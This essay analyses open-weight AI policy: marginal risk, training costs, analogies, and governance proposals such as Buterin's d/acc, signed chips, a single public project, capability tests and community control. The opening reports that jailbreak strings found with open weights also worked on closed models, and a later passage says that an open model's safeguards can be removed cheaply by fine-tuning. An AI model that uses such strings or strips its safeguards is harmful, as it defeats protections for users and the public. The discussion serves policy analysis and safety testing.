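Publishing one model can also expose others to attack. Researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that made a model obey requests it should have refused. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This suggests that keeping weights secret is not enough protection, although the companies could also use the discovery to improve their safeguards.

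Seger and colleagues did not think the models of 2023 had reached the most dangerous level, but they advised developers to assume that the next generation might. GLM-5.3 has since brought the danger they feared from hacking much closer. Their forecast looks less complete on defence. They thought AI-based defences were still underdeveloped, but by July 2026 Hugging Face was using an open-weight model to investigate a break-in.

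### Marginal risk

A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little danger if the same instructions are in every library. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add beyond what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. Their method has six steps:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and the resources they have.
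2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

They checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse against this list and found that six left out at least part of it. The omissions helped to explain why researchers kept talking past one another, though they didn't make the studies wrong. Researchers might count how many dangerous facts a model could supply, for example, and critics would reply that those facts were already online.

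In one of the two cases they examined, Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models considerably increased the risk of people making sexual images of others without their consent. People had long faked such pictures with Photoshop, but open models made it much easier for those without the skill. Users could adapt a model to depict a particular victim, and many of these models ran on an ordinary phone or laptop.

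They rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low. Attackers already had programs for this, and there was no evidence that any had succeeded with an open model. Defenders could use AI too and had better access to their own systems. They assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools and would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

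Those assumptions look much weaker since an attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks in 2026. The low rating now applies only to the models of early 2024. The method has lasted better, because step 6 made clear what would overturn the answer, but few evaluators have adopted it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. It adds that a comparison on the day of release can't settle how much harm will follow, because users can later train the model further and weaken its safeguards.

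A deeper problem with marginal risk is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose five successive models each make an attack 20% easier than the one before. Every developer can truthfully say that its model added little, but together they have made the attack about two and a half times as easy (1.2<sup>5</sup> ≈ 2.5). Shevlane and Dafoe had anticipated this kind of argument. They advised researchers to ignore the chance that somebody else would soon publish the same thing, and to ask which decision they would want their whole field to make.

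Their advice works for a field that can act together but less well for one developer or one country. If an equally capable model is already on the internet, withholding a second one prevents very little harm. Marginal risk is therefore the better test for a single release, and cumulative effect for a general rule.

Disagreements about biological weapons are often mainly about step 3. Frank argues in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* that the real obstacles for an attacker are practical skill, materials and access to a laboratory, none of which a text generator provides. Two studies from early 2024, cited by Kapoor and colleagues, partly support him. They found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone.

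Those results apply to much weaker models. Frank's argument is strongest for materials and weakest for skill, because a model that can diagnose why an experiment failed supplies some of the help an experienced colleague would. He also says that most of the AI industry doesn't believe in these dangers, but that is poor evidence because many companies profit from open models.

### The components of openness

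Most of this debate treats a model as either open or closed. Nobel and colleagues think this habit comes from open-source software, where the source code mattered far more than any other component. They divide an AI system into eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, applications, and the people who do the work. Each can be more or less open. The French company Mistral, for example, published the weights of its 7B model but refused to describe the training data because of competition.

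Dividing AI into components helps because people want openness for different reasons. A researcher looking for the source of a model's bias needs the training data, and a small company that fears monopoly should worry about chips. The components also limit one another, since published weights are of little use to someone who can't get suitable hardware.

Nobel and colleagues warn that an all-or-nothing view makes a ban look like the natural alternative to full openness. California's SB 1047 bill would have required safety certifications that the most advanced open-weight models could not have obtained, because their developers can't update or monitor every copy. The governor vetoed it in 2024. American lawmakers had restricted some kinds of open-source software, including strong encryption, but had never come close to banning open-source software in general.

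Dividing AI into components is less useful for judging misuse, because the weights matter much more than the other components. Seger and colleagues note that anyone with a model's weights and basic design can easily write the code to run it, or have a chatbot write that code. A developer that publishes the weights gives an attacker nearly everything they need, even if it keeps its data, training code and system prompt secret.

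### Running a model and training its successor

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing and running them costs little, but training them is expensive. Seger and colleagues estimated the difference for Meta's Llama-2-70B. Meta reported that training took 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which at $1 to $2 an hour comes to between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. Running a copy took two of these chips, at about $4 an hour for the pair. Even at the lower estimate, training cost as much as running one copy continuously for 49 years. Leading models of the time already cost $10 million to $100 million in computing, and forecasters expected $1 billion to $10 billion within years.

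This difference changed the blogger Scott Alexander's view of openness. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he recalls objecting to OpenAI's original plan, from around 2016, to be open. He then expected advanced AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could become a leading developer. Now, he writes, people with an open-weight model can "use it but not improve upon it".

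People adapt open models all the time. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports more than 200,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone. But teaching a model local law or a company's paperwork is much cheaper than training a more capable one.

The high cost of building a successor model mostly helps safety. A criminal who downloads a dangerous model can misuse it but probably can't build the next, more dangerous one. The few companies that can are easier for governments to watch. Alexander also expects closed models to remain about six months ahead of open ones, so developers of closed models should discover new dangers first.

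Partly for these reasons, he is neutral about restricting open weights. He expects misuse to start with small disasters and governments to react quickly to them. He argues that AI would make a biological attack twice as deadly before it made one a thousand times as deadly. He concedes that because such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, there may be no small attack to serve as a warning.

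Alexander's argument has another weakness. A government that banned open models after the first disaster could stop new releases, but the model that caused the disaster would still be on thousands of computers. His plan therefore depends on training being too expensive for attackers to improve the models they already have. In that case, the best model published before the ban would roughly limit what they could do.

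Training a model of any given ability becomes cheaper as chips and methods improve. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that an equally capable model would have cost $450,000 by September 2022. Over the same period, the cost of training the most advanced models rose. Expensive chips can therefore keep most people from building models with the newest abilities for some time, but they become a weaker barrier each year to reproducing abilities that already exist.

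The high cost of training AI models tends to concentrate power. Redis's users had an alternative because outside engineers could continue the program. An open-weight model, however, soon goes out of date. Most governments, universities and startups will never be able to train a leading model from scratch, according to Just Security, so they will build on whatever others publish. Chinese models made up 41% of the previous year's downloads on Hugging Face. If a handful of Chinese companies stopped publishing models, many of these users would have no comparable alternative.

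Open weights don't remove the chokepoints earlier in the supply chain either. Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to increase competition among companies that build on AI, but not among chipmakers. Nobel and colleagues explain how chipmakers keep their customers. Google rents out its AI chips but doesn't sell them, and developers who write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips, find it hard to switch to another maker.

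Governments can also use the chip chokepoint, but with limited effect. Just Security argues that American export controls have gained the United States time but no longer determine who leads in AI, since Chinese companies have kept releasing better models despite them.

The scarcity of chips creates a trade-off between safety and independence. It makes it hard for a criminal to build a more dangerous model, and equally hard for a university or a small country to stop depending on a few companies. A much cheaper way of training models would make both easier.

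### Choosing an analogy to suit the conclusion

People often choose a comparison for the conclusion it supports. Frank, who defends open models, calls them infrastructure and complains that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has likened AI models to a nuclear bomb. Writers can also draw opposite lessons from accurate descriptions of the same example. Brookings cites Android, Google's operating system for phones, as evidence that open systems can support highly profitable products, though it admits the analogy is imperfect. Nobel and colleagues cite Android as a warning, because Google published the code and still ended up with more customers, more control over them and no new competitors.

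The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies for AI, from a brain to a weapon, and describes how they affect policy. Analogies influence which technologies people invest in, what researchers study, which problems reach the political agenda, how officials think about those problems and how courts rule. For example, comparing data to oil implies that it belongs to whoever extracts it, while comparing it to sunlight implies that everyone should share it and draws attention away from privacy.

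In copyright cases, artists have called image generators collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders compare the generators to an inspector who measures paintings without copying them. A judge who accepts either comparison has largely decided the case.

Experiments suggest that words alone have a modest effect. In a 2011 study that the Institute for Law & AI describes, people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to favour tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to prevention. But most people in both groups wanted tougher policing.

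*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 815 responses from Americans who had read articles about AI. Some articles described AI systems in human terms, such as saying that they "think", and others avoided such terms. The wording made no substantial difference to readers' views, but a separate set of articles warning of AI's dangers did change people's minds. The study covered only immediate reactions and did not test historical comparisons. A comparison with the Clipper chip or the atomic bomb may resemble those warnings more than a change of wording, because it is a claim about what will happen.

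Analogies can still be useful despite these limits. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the lessons remain useful although the technologies are very different. A failed policy can be as instructive as a successful one. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. A country that is behind in AI might well react the same way to a treaty that would keep it behind.

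A comparison is safest when limited to the feature the two cases share. The Clipper chip, for instance, is better evidence about how hard safeguards are to enforce than about who gets hurt when they fail. Several of the works Hatz reviews compare AI chips to enriched uranium, since both are scarce physical materials that a few suppliers control. This comparison holds while a developer is training a model but fails once the developer publishes the weights, because people can then copy the model without more chips, whereas every additional bomb requires more uranium.

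## Proposals for AI that draw on these cases

Most people who argue from encryption, open-source software or cryptocurrency want to defend or block a rule. A few have designed arrangements for advanced AI. They disagree mainly about whether anyone should be able to stop a dangerous system and, if so, who.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin calls his approach d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for defence, decentralisation, democracy and "differential", which means speeding up some technologies more than others. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responded to a manifesto for faster progress by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agreed that delay does great harm, and noted that even the two world wars look small beside a century of rising life expectancy. But he thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit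 would not lead to the right direction by itself.

The plan is to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack and don't need a stronger central authority. A second essay, *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025), describes a hypothetical epidemic in 2042. Filters already clean the air in many buildings, an update lets pocket air testers detect the new virus, and medical facilities prepare to make a vaccine from published instructions. The outbreak fades within two months, although 40% of people ignore the basic precautions.

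Strong encryption is probably the best precedent for d/acc, since it protects people without anybody's permission and is little use for attacking others. Buterin's example is Switzerland, which is easy to trade with and hard to invade. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, quotes that passage and a less encouraging one about Gitcoin, a programme that funds Ethereum projects. After some of the largest grants went to Twitter influencers, Buterin proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's grant, and many people hated the idea. He concluded that groups find it much harder to agree on punishing harm than on rewarding good work, which is why even very democratic organisations often leave the response to harm to a central board. Arbitrum's emergency council is an example of such a board.

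Critics concerned with AI safety replied that there may not be time. If general AI is three years away and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) follows three years later, the world can't secure its software and clean its air first. Buterin considered this the strongest objection to his first essay and proposed two ways to gain time.

Buterin's milder proposal is legal liability for harm. He would start with the people who use AI, then add the companies that offer it and those that develop it, because many users could not pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable, to give them a reason to secure it. Liability would weigh more heavily on developers who keep control of a model than on those who give it up. Buterin compares this to a tax on control and finds it reasonable. The Tornado Cash case suggests this difference could be a serious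 flaw, because developers could avoid the tax by publishing the weights.

### Chips that need weekly signatures

The stronger measure would make it possible to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one or two years if AI were close to getting out of control. Every AI chip made for data centres would contain a secure module. Each week the module would need new signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, and the chip would stop working if any signature was missing. Consumer devices would be exempt.

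The signatures would not name particular chips, so the three bodies could only keep all of them running or none, and could not exempt an ally or an army. This matters to Buterin because he thinks armed forces are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own forces from safety laws.

Because all three have to sign, any one of them could stop the world's industrial AI, deliberately or by mistake. If each body has a 99% chance of signing on time in any week, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 156 signatures needed in a year is 0.99<sup>156</sup>, or about 21%. If each is 99.9% reliable, the chance rises to about 86%. Accepting two signatures out of three would prevent most accidental stoppages, but a pause would then need two bodies to refuse.

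Chips made before the rule would keep running, and a government with its own factories could leave the module out. Buterin accepts that any such pause is temporary, since a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later. He also doubts that a free world can hold technology back for long, because whoever finds a way round the limits gains an advantage. Nielsen is more hopeful, pointing out that people have given up asbestos, CFCs and other dangerous products despite the profits. But manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, while a more capable AI model has no obvious substitute.

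### The debate with Guillaume Verdon

Guillaume Verdon, who founded the company Extropic and posts online as Beff Jezos, thinks this caution is misplaced. He speaks for effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which favours developing AI as fast as possible, and he expects fast, open progress to spread power by itself. He and Buterin debated on a16z crypto's podcast in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (25 March 2026). The venture capital firm a16z reposted the episode as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (9 April 2026). According to the podcast's summary, Buterin wanted to accelerate more carefully to avoid concentrated power and a loss of control. They also disagreed about whether anyone can steer acceleration.

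Buterin had given one reason to doubt that speed spreads power in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers. If every AI system grows at the same percentage rate, a system that starts twice as capable as its rival stays twice as capable. If growth itself speeds up as a system becomes more capable, the leader pulls away. One simple model of this is dx/dt = x², where x is capability and t is time:

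| Time | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 times |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 times |

An AI system that helps to design its successor might grow in this way. The rival could catch up if the leader published its weights, so Verdon's position depends on companies continuing to publish their weights when they have most to gain by stopping. The gap between open and closed models was narrower in 2026, which gives Verdon some support, although a growing lead would first appear in unreleased models.

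### One publicly controlled project

Others propose putting the most advanced AI work into a single project under public control. The government would hold the weights, decide who could use the models and stop private companies from training more powerful ones. Supporters usually cite as a precedent the Manhattan Project, in which the US government built the first atomic bombs.

The main argument for a single project is that it would reduce racing. If two companies each believe that a new model needs three more months of testing, either may still release early because it expects the other to. A single project has no domestic rival, so it can finish the tests. It would also be easier to guard, since the government would have one set of weights and one group of staff to protect from spies, instead of several.

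Both advantages are uncertain. Another country may speed up its own work when it sees a national project, much as the Soviet Union read the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead. A single project would also be a more valuable target, because one successful theft would yield all of its work. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson found it very unclear whether one project or several would be better overall, but tentatively guessed that one would be worse because it would concentrate power.

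Buterin argued in 2023 that AI makes this kind of concentration more dangerous than it used to be. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, he observes that OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and fears that similar technology could let 500 people control a country. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, and that check would disappear if machines did their work.

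A single project would also remove the outsiders who find its mistakes. In the Fable 5 dispute, Amazon's researchers found the weakness and Anthropic used other developers' models to check how serious it was. With only one project, there would have been no rival models for comparison, and customers would have had no other supplier.

Supporters can reply that public control could be divided, with a legislature, a court and several allied governments each holding a veto over major decisions. The Clipper chip divided control in a similar way, but only between two agencies of the same government. Divided control would require independent reviewers who understand the technology, but the project would employ most people with that knowledge.

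Some versions of the plan are also meant to defeat a rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to win a decisive lead and then make China accept limits on its computing power. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control, and would prefer equal limits on everyone. His followers seemed to share his distrust. In polls on three platforms, described in his 2023 essay, he asked whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years. They overwhelmingly chose delay, whichever of three monopolists he named. The result surprised him, though his followers are not a representative sample.

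### Rules triggered by measured capability

A government could instead leave AI development with many companies and regulate what their models can do. The law would list dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and set a threshold for each. Any model that reached a threshold would have to meet the same safety standard, whether or not its developer published the weights. Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests of this kind in July 2026.

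Earlier proposals used training cost to decide which models to regulate, because it is easy to measure. California's failed bill SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin points out that DeepSeek then trained its V3 model for a reported $6 million, and that newer models such as OpenAI's o1 shifted much of the cost from training to running the model. A limit based on ability would not go out of date like this. It would also avoid the odd incentive in the Tornado Cash ruling, because a developer could not escape the rule by giving up control.

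Developers know their models best but have an interest in seeing them pass safety tests, so they should not be the only testers. A government centre such as CAISI could run the main tests and let independent laboratories repeat them. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of work that combines cryptocurrency and AI, point out that choosing tests and setting the standard for release involve judgements about values as well as technical skill. A legislature should probably decide how much risk is acceptable and leave the measurement to the testers.

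The test has to match the way people will use the model. Testers can judge a closed model with its filters in place, but they should try to remove an open-weight model's safeguards and train it further, because users will do the same. NIST found that someone could remove GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars, which suggests that testers should budget at least that much for the attempt.

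Testers also need to know that the model they approved is the one the company runs. With open weights, they can compare a checksum of the published files. A closed service could substitute another model without telling them. The survey describes trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a chip that can certify which program produced an answer. These environments work only if people trust the hardware and its operator. Checking an answer by repeating the calculation is hard because different chips round numbers differently, so the same model can give slightly different results. One system that Allen and colleagues describe therefore accepts differences within limits measured beforehand.

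If a closed model failed a test, better filters might be enough, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to remove the ability itself or keep the weights private, perhaps selling access through its own service. The main objection, as with Amodei's plan, is that such a rule could amount to a ban on some open-weight models. The best reply is that open-weight models deserve a stricter test because a developer who makes a mistake cannot withdraw the ability after release. To keep the rule from becoming a general ban on open-weight models, the law could limit it to a few abilities and require testers to publish their evidence, which the Commerce Department did not do in June 2026.

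Foreign developers are harder to regulate. The government can download and test a foreign open-weight model without permission, but only after its release. If the model failed, the government could order hosting sites and cloud companies to stop offering it, which would keep most businesses from using it but not criminals with private copies. The government has more leverage over foreign developers of closed models, because it could bar them from its market until they submitted to tests. To prevent a dangerous release abroad, it would need an agreement with the other government or enough control over the chip supply to make developers accept testing as a condition of buying chips. Neither would reliably constrain an army that trained a model in secret.

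### Community decisions about training

None of these plans gives the people who live with AI much say in how developers train it. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) looks for an alternative to company or state control in the work of Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied communities that shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Some of these communities had managed their resources well for centuries, and Ostrom identified eight principles behind their success. For example, members knew who could use the resource, monitored one another and punished minor offences lightly. The principle that most clearly separates a commons from a company is collective choice, which lets most people affected by the rules help to change them.

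Garrido-Merchán applies these principles to data, computing power, models, knowledge (including tests) and energy. Examples include BigScience, which trained its BLOOM model on a publicly funded supercomputer, and data cooperatives, whose members jointly decide how others may use their data. The taxonomy also lists ways such projects can fail. Companies may call a product open while keeping control of it, participants may take without contributing, and a community may be unable to get enough chips.

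Ostrom's first principle is also hard to apply to AI. A fishing village can work out who fishes there, but a widely used model affects people who have never heard of its developer. If only contributors vote, they may ignore everyone else's interests, but if everyone affected can vote, few voters will know enough about the technical choices.

Allen and colleagues deal with the second difficulty by considering each decision in training separately:

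| Decision | Suitable for a community vote? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the first stage of training | Mostly not | There is far too much for people to review |
| Data for later fine-tuning | Yes | The amount is manageable and affects the model's behaviour and biases |
| The model's internal structure | No | These are technical choices |
| Values and behaviour | Yes | The choice depends on what people want |
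| Tests and standards for release | Partly | Values matter, but so does technical knowledge |

Researchers have already tried putting a model's values to a vote. In Collective Constitutional AI, a project that involved Anthropic, members of the public suggested and voted on written principles, which the developers then used to train a model. That model showed less social bias than one trained on standard principles. OpenAI funded similar experiments, but public opinion kept shifting, the participants were not representative, and the researchers struggled to combine opposing views on divisive questions. Allen and colleagues found that no major company had meaningfully put community control into practice, and they saw little commercial reason for one to do so.

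Giving each token one vote would repeat the concentration found in most DAOs. Quadratic voting is meant to reduce this concentration by giving each person votes equal to the square root of their tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes, the same as 100 people with one token each. But if the large holder can split the tokens evenly among 100 addresses, each address gets 10 votes, for a total of 1,000. The method therefore requires proof that each voter is a different person. Systems for proving this are still imperfect, and many cryptocurrency users dislike identity checks.

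A bigger objection is that a smart contract can't carry out a vote on training, because training takes place on the developer's own chips. Allen and colleagues discuss requiring the developer to deposit money, which it would lose unless it proved that it had followed the vote. A blockchain is too slow to repeat the training, so it would need another way to settle disputes.

For simpler calculations, some networks let two parties who disagree compare their records at the halfway point. If the records match there, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. They keep halving until one step remains, which the blockchain then checks. A calculation with a million steps takes about 20 rounds, because 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576. Training is much harder to check because of the vast amount of data and the small differences between chips, and according to the survey, current methods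 are far from ready for leading models.

Supporters can answer that a community can start with published weights, vote on the data and principles for fine-tuning, and run its own version without having to control a company's model. Communities with different values could then have different models. This gives members a real say in how their model behaves, but they still depend on whoever trained the original, and a community could vote to remove the model's safeguards.

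### Powers and emergencies

The proposals would leave very different people able to respond to a dangerous model:

| Proposal | Power it spreads | Power it concentrates | Who could act in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive technology | Protection from attacks | Little, though someone has to decide what to fund | Anyone could protect themselves, but nobody could stop the model |
| Chips with weekly signatures | The decision to pause, among three bodies | Control of nearly all industrial AI computing | Any one of the three bodies, within about a week |
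| One public project | Little, unless independent bodies hold vetoes | Training, release and access | The project's leaders, immediately, but only for its own models |
| Capability tests | Development stays with many companies | Choice of tests and pass marks | The regulator, through developers, cloud companies and hosting sites |
| Community decisions | Choices about values and behaviour | Votes, if the community counts tokens | Whoever runs the model, or an elected council |

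None of these proposals would fully deal with the open-weight model that can attack water plants. A chip pause would stop most data centres, including any the water companies used for defence, while an attacker with enough consumer hardware could carry on. The leaders of a public project could lend the water companies a better model, and a regulator could make the dangerous one harder to find. But only defensive work at the plants would protect them from private copies, and that work has to begin before anybody knows which model will be dangerous.
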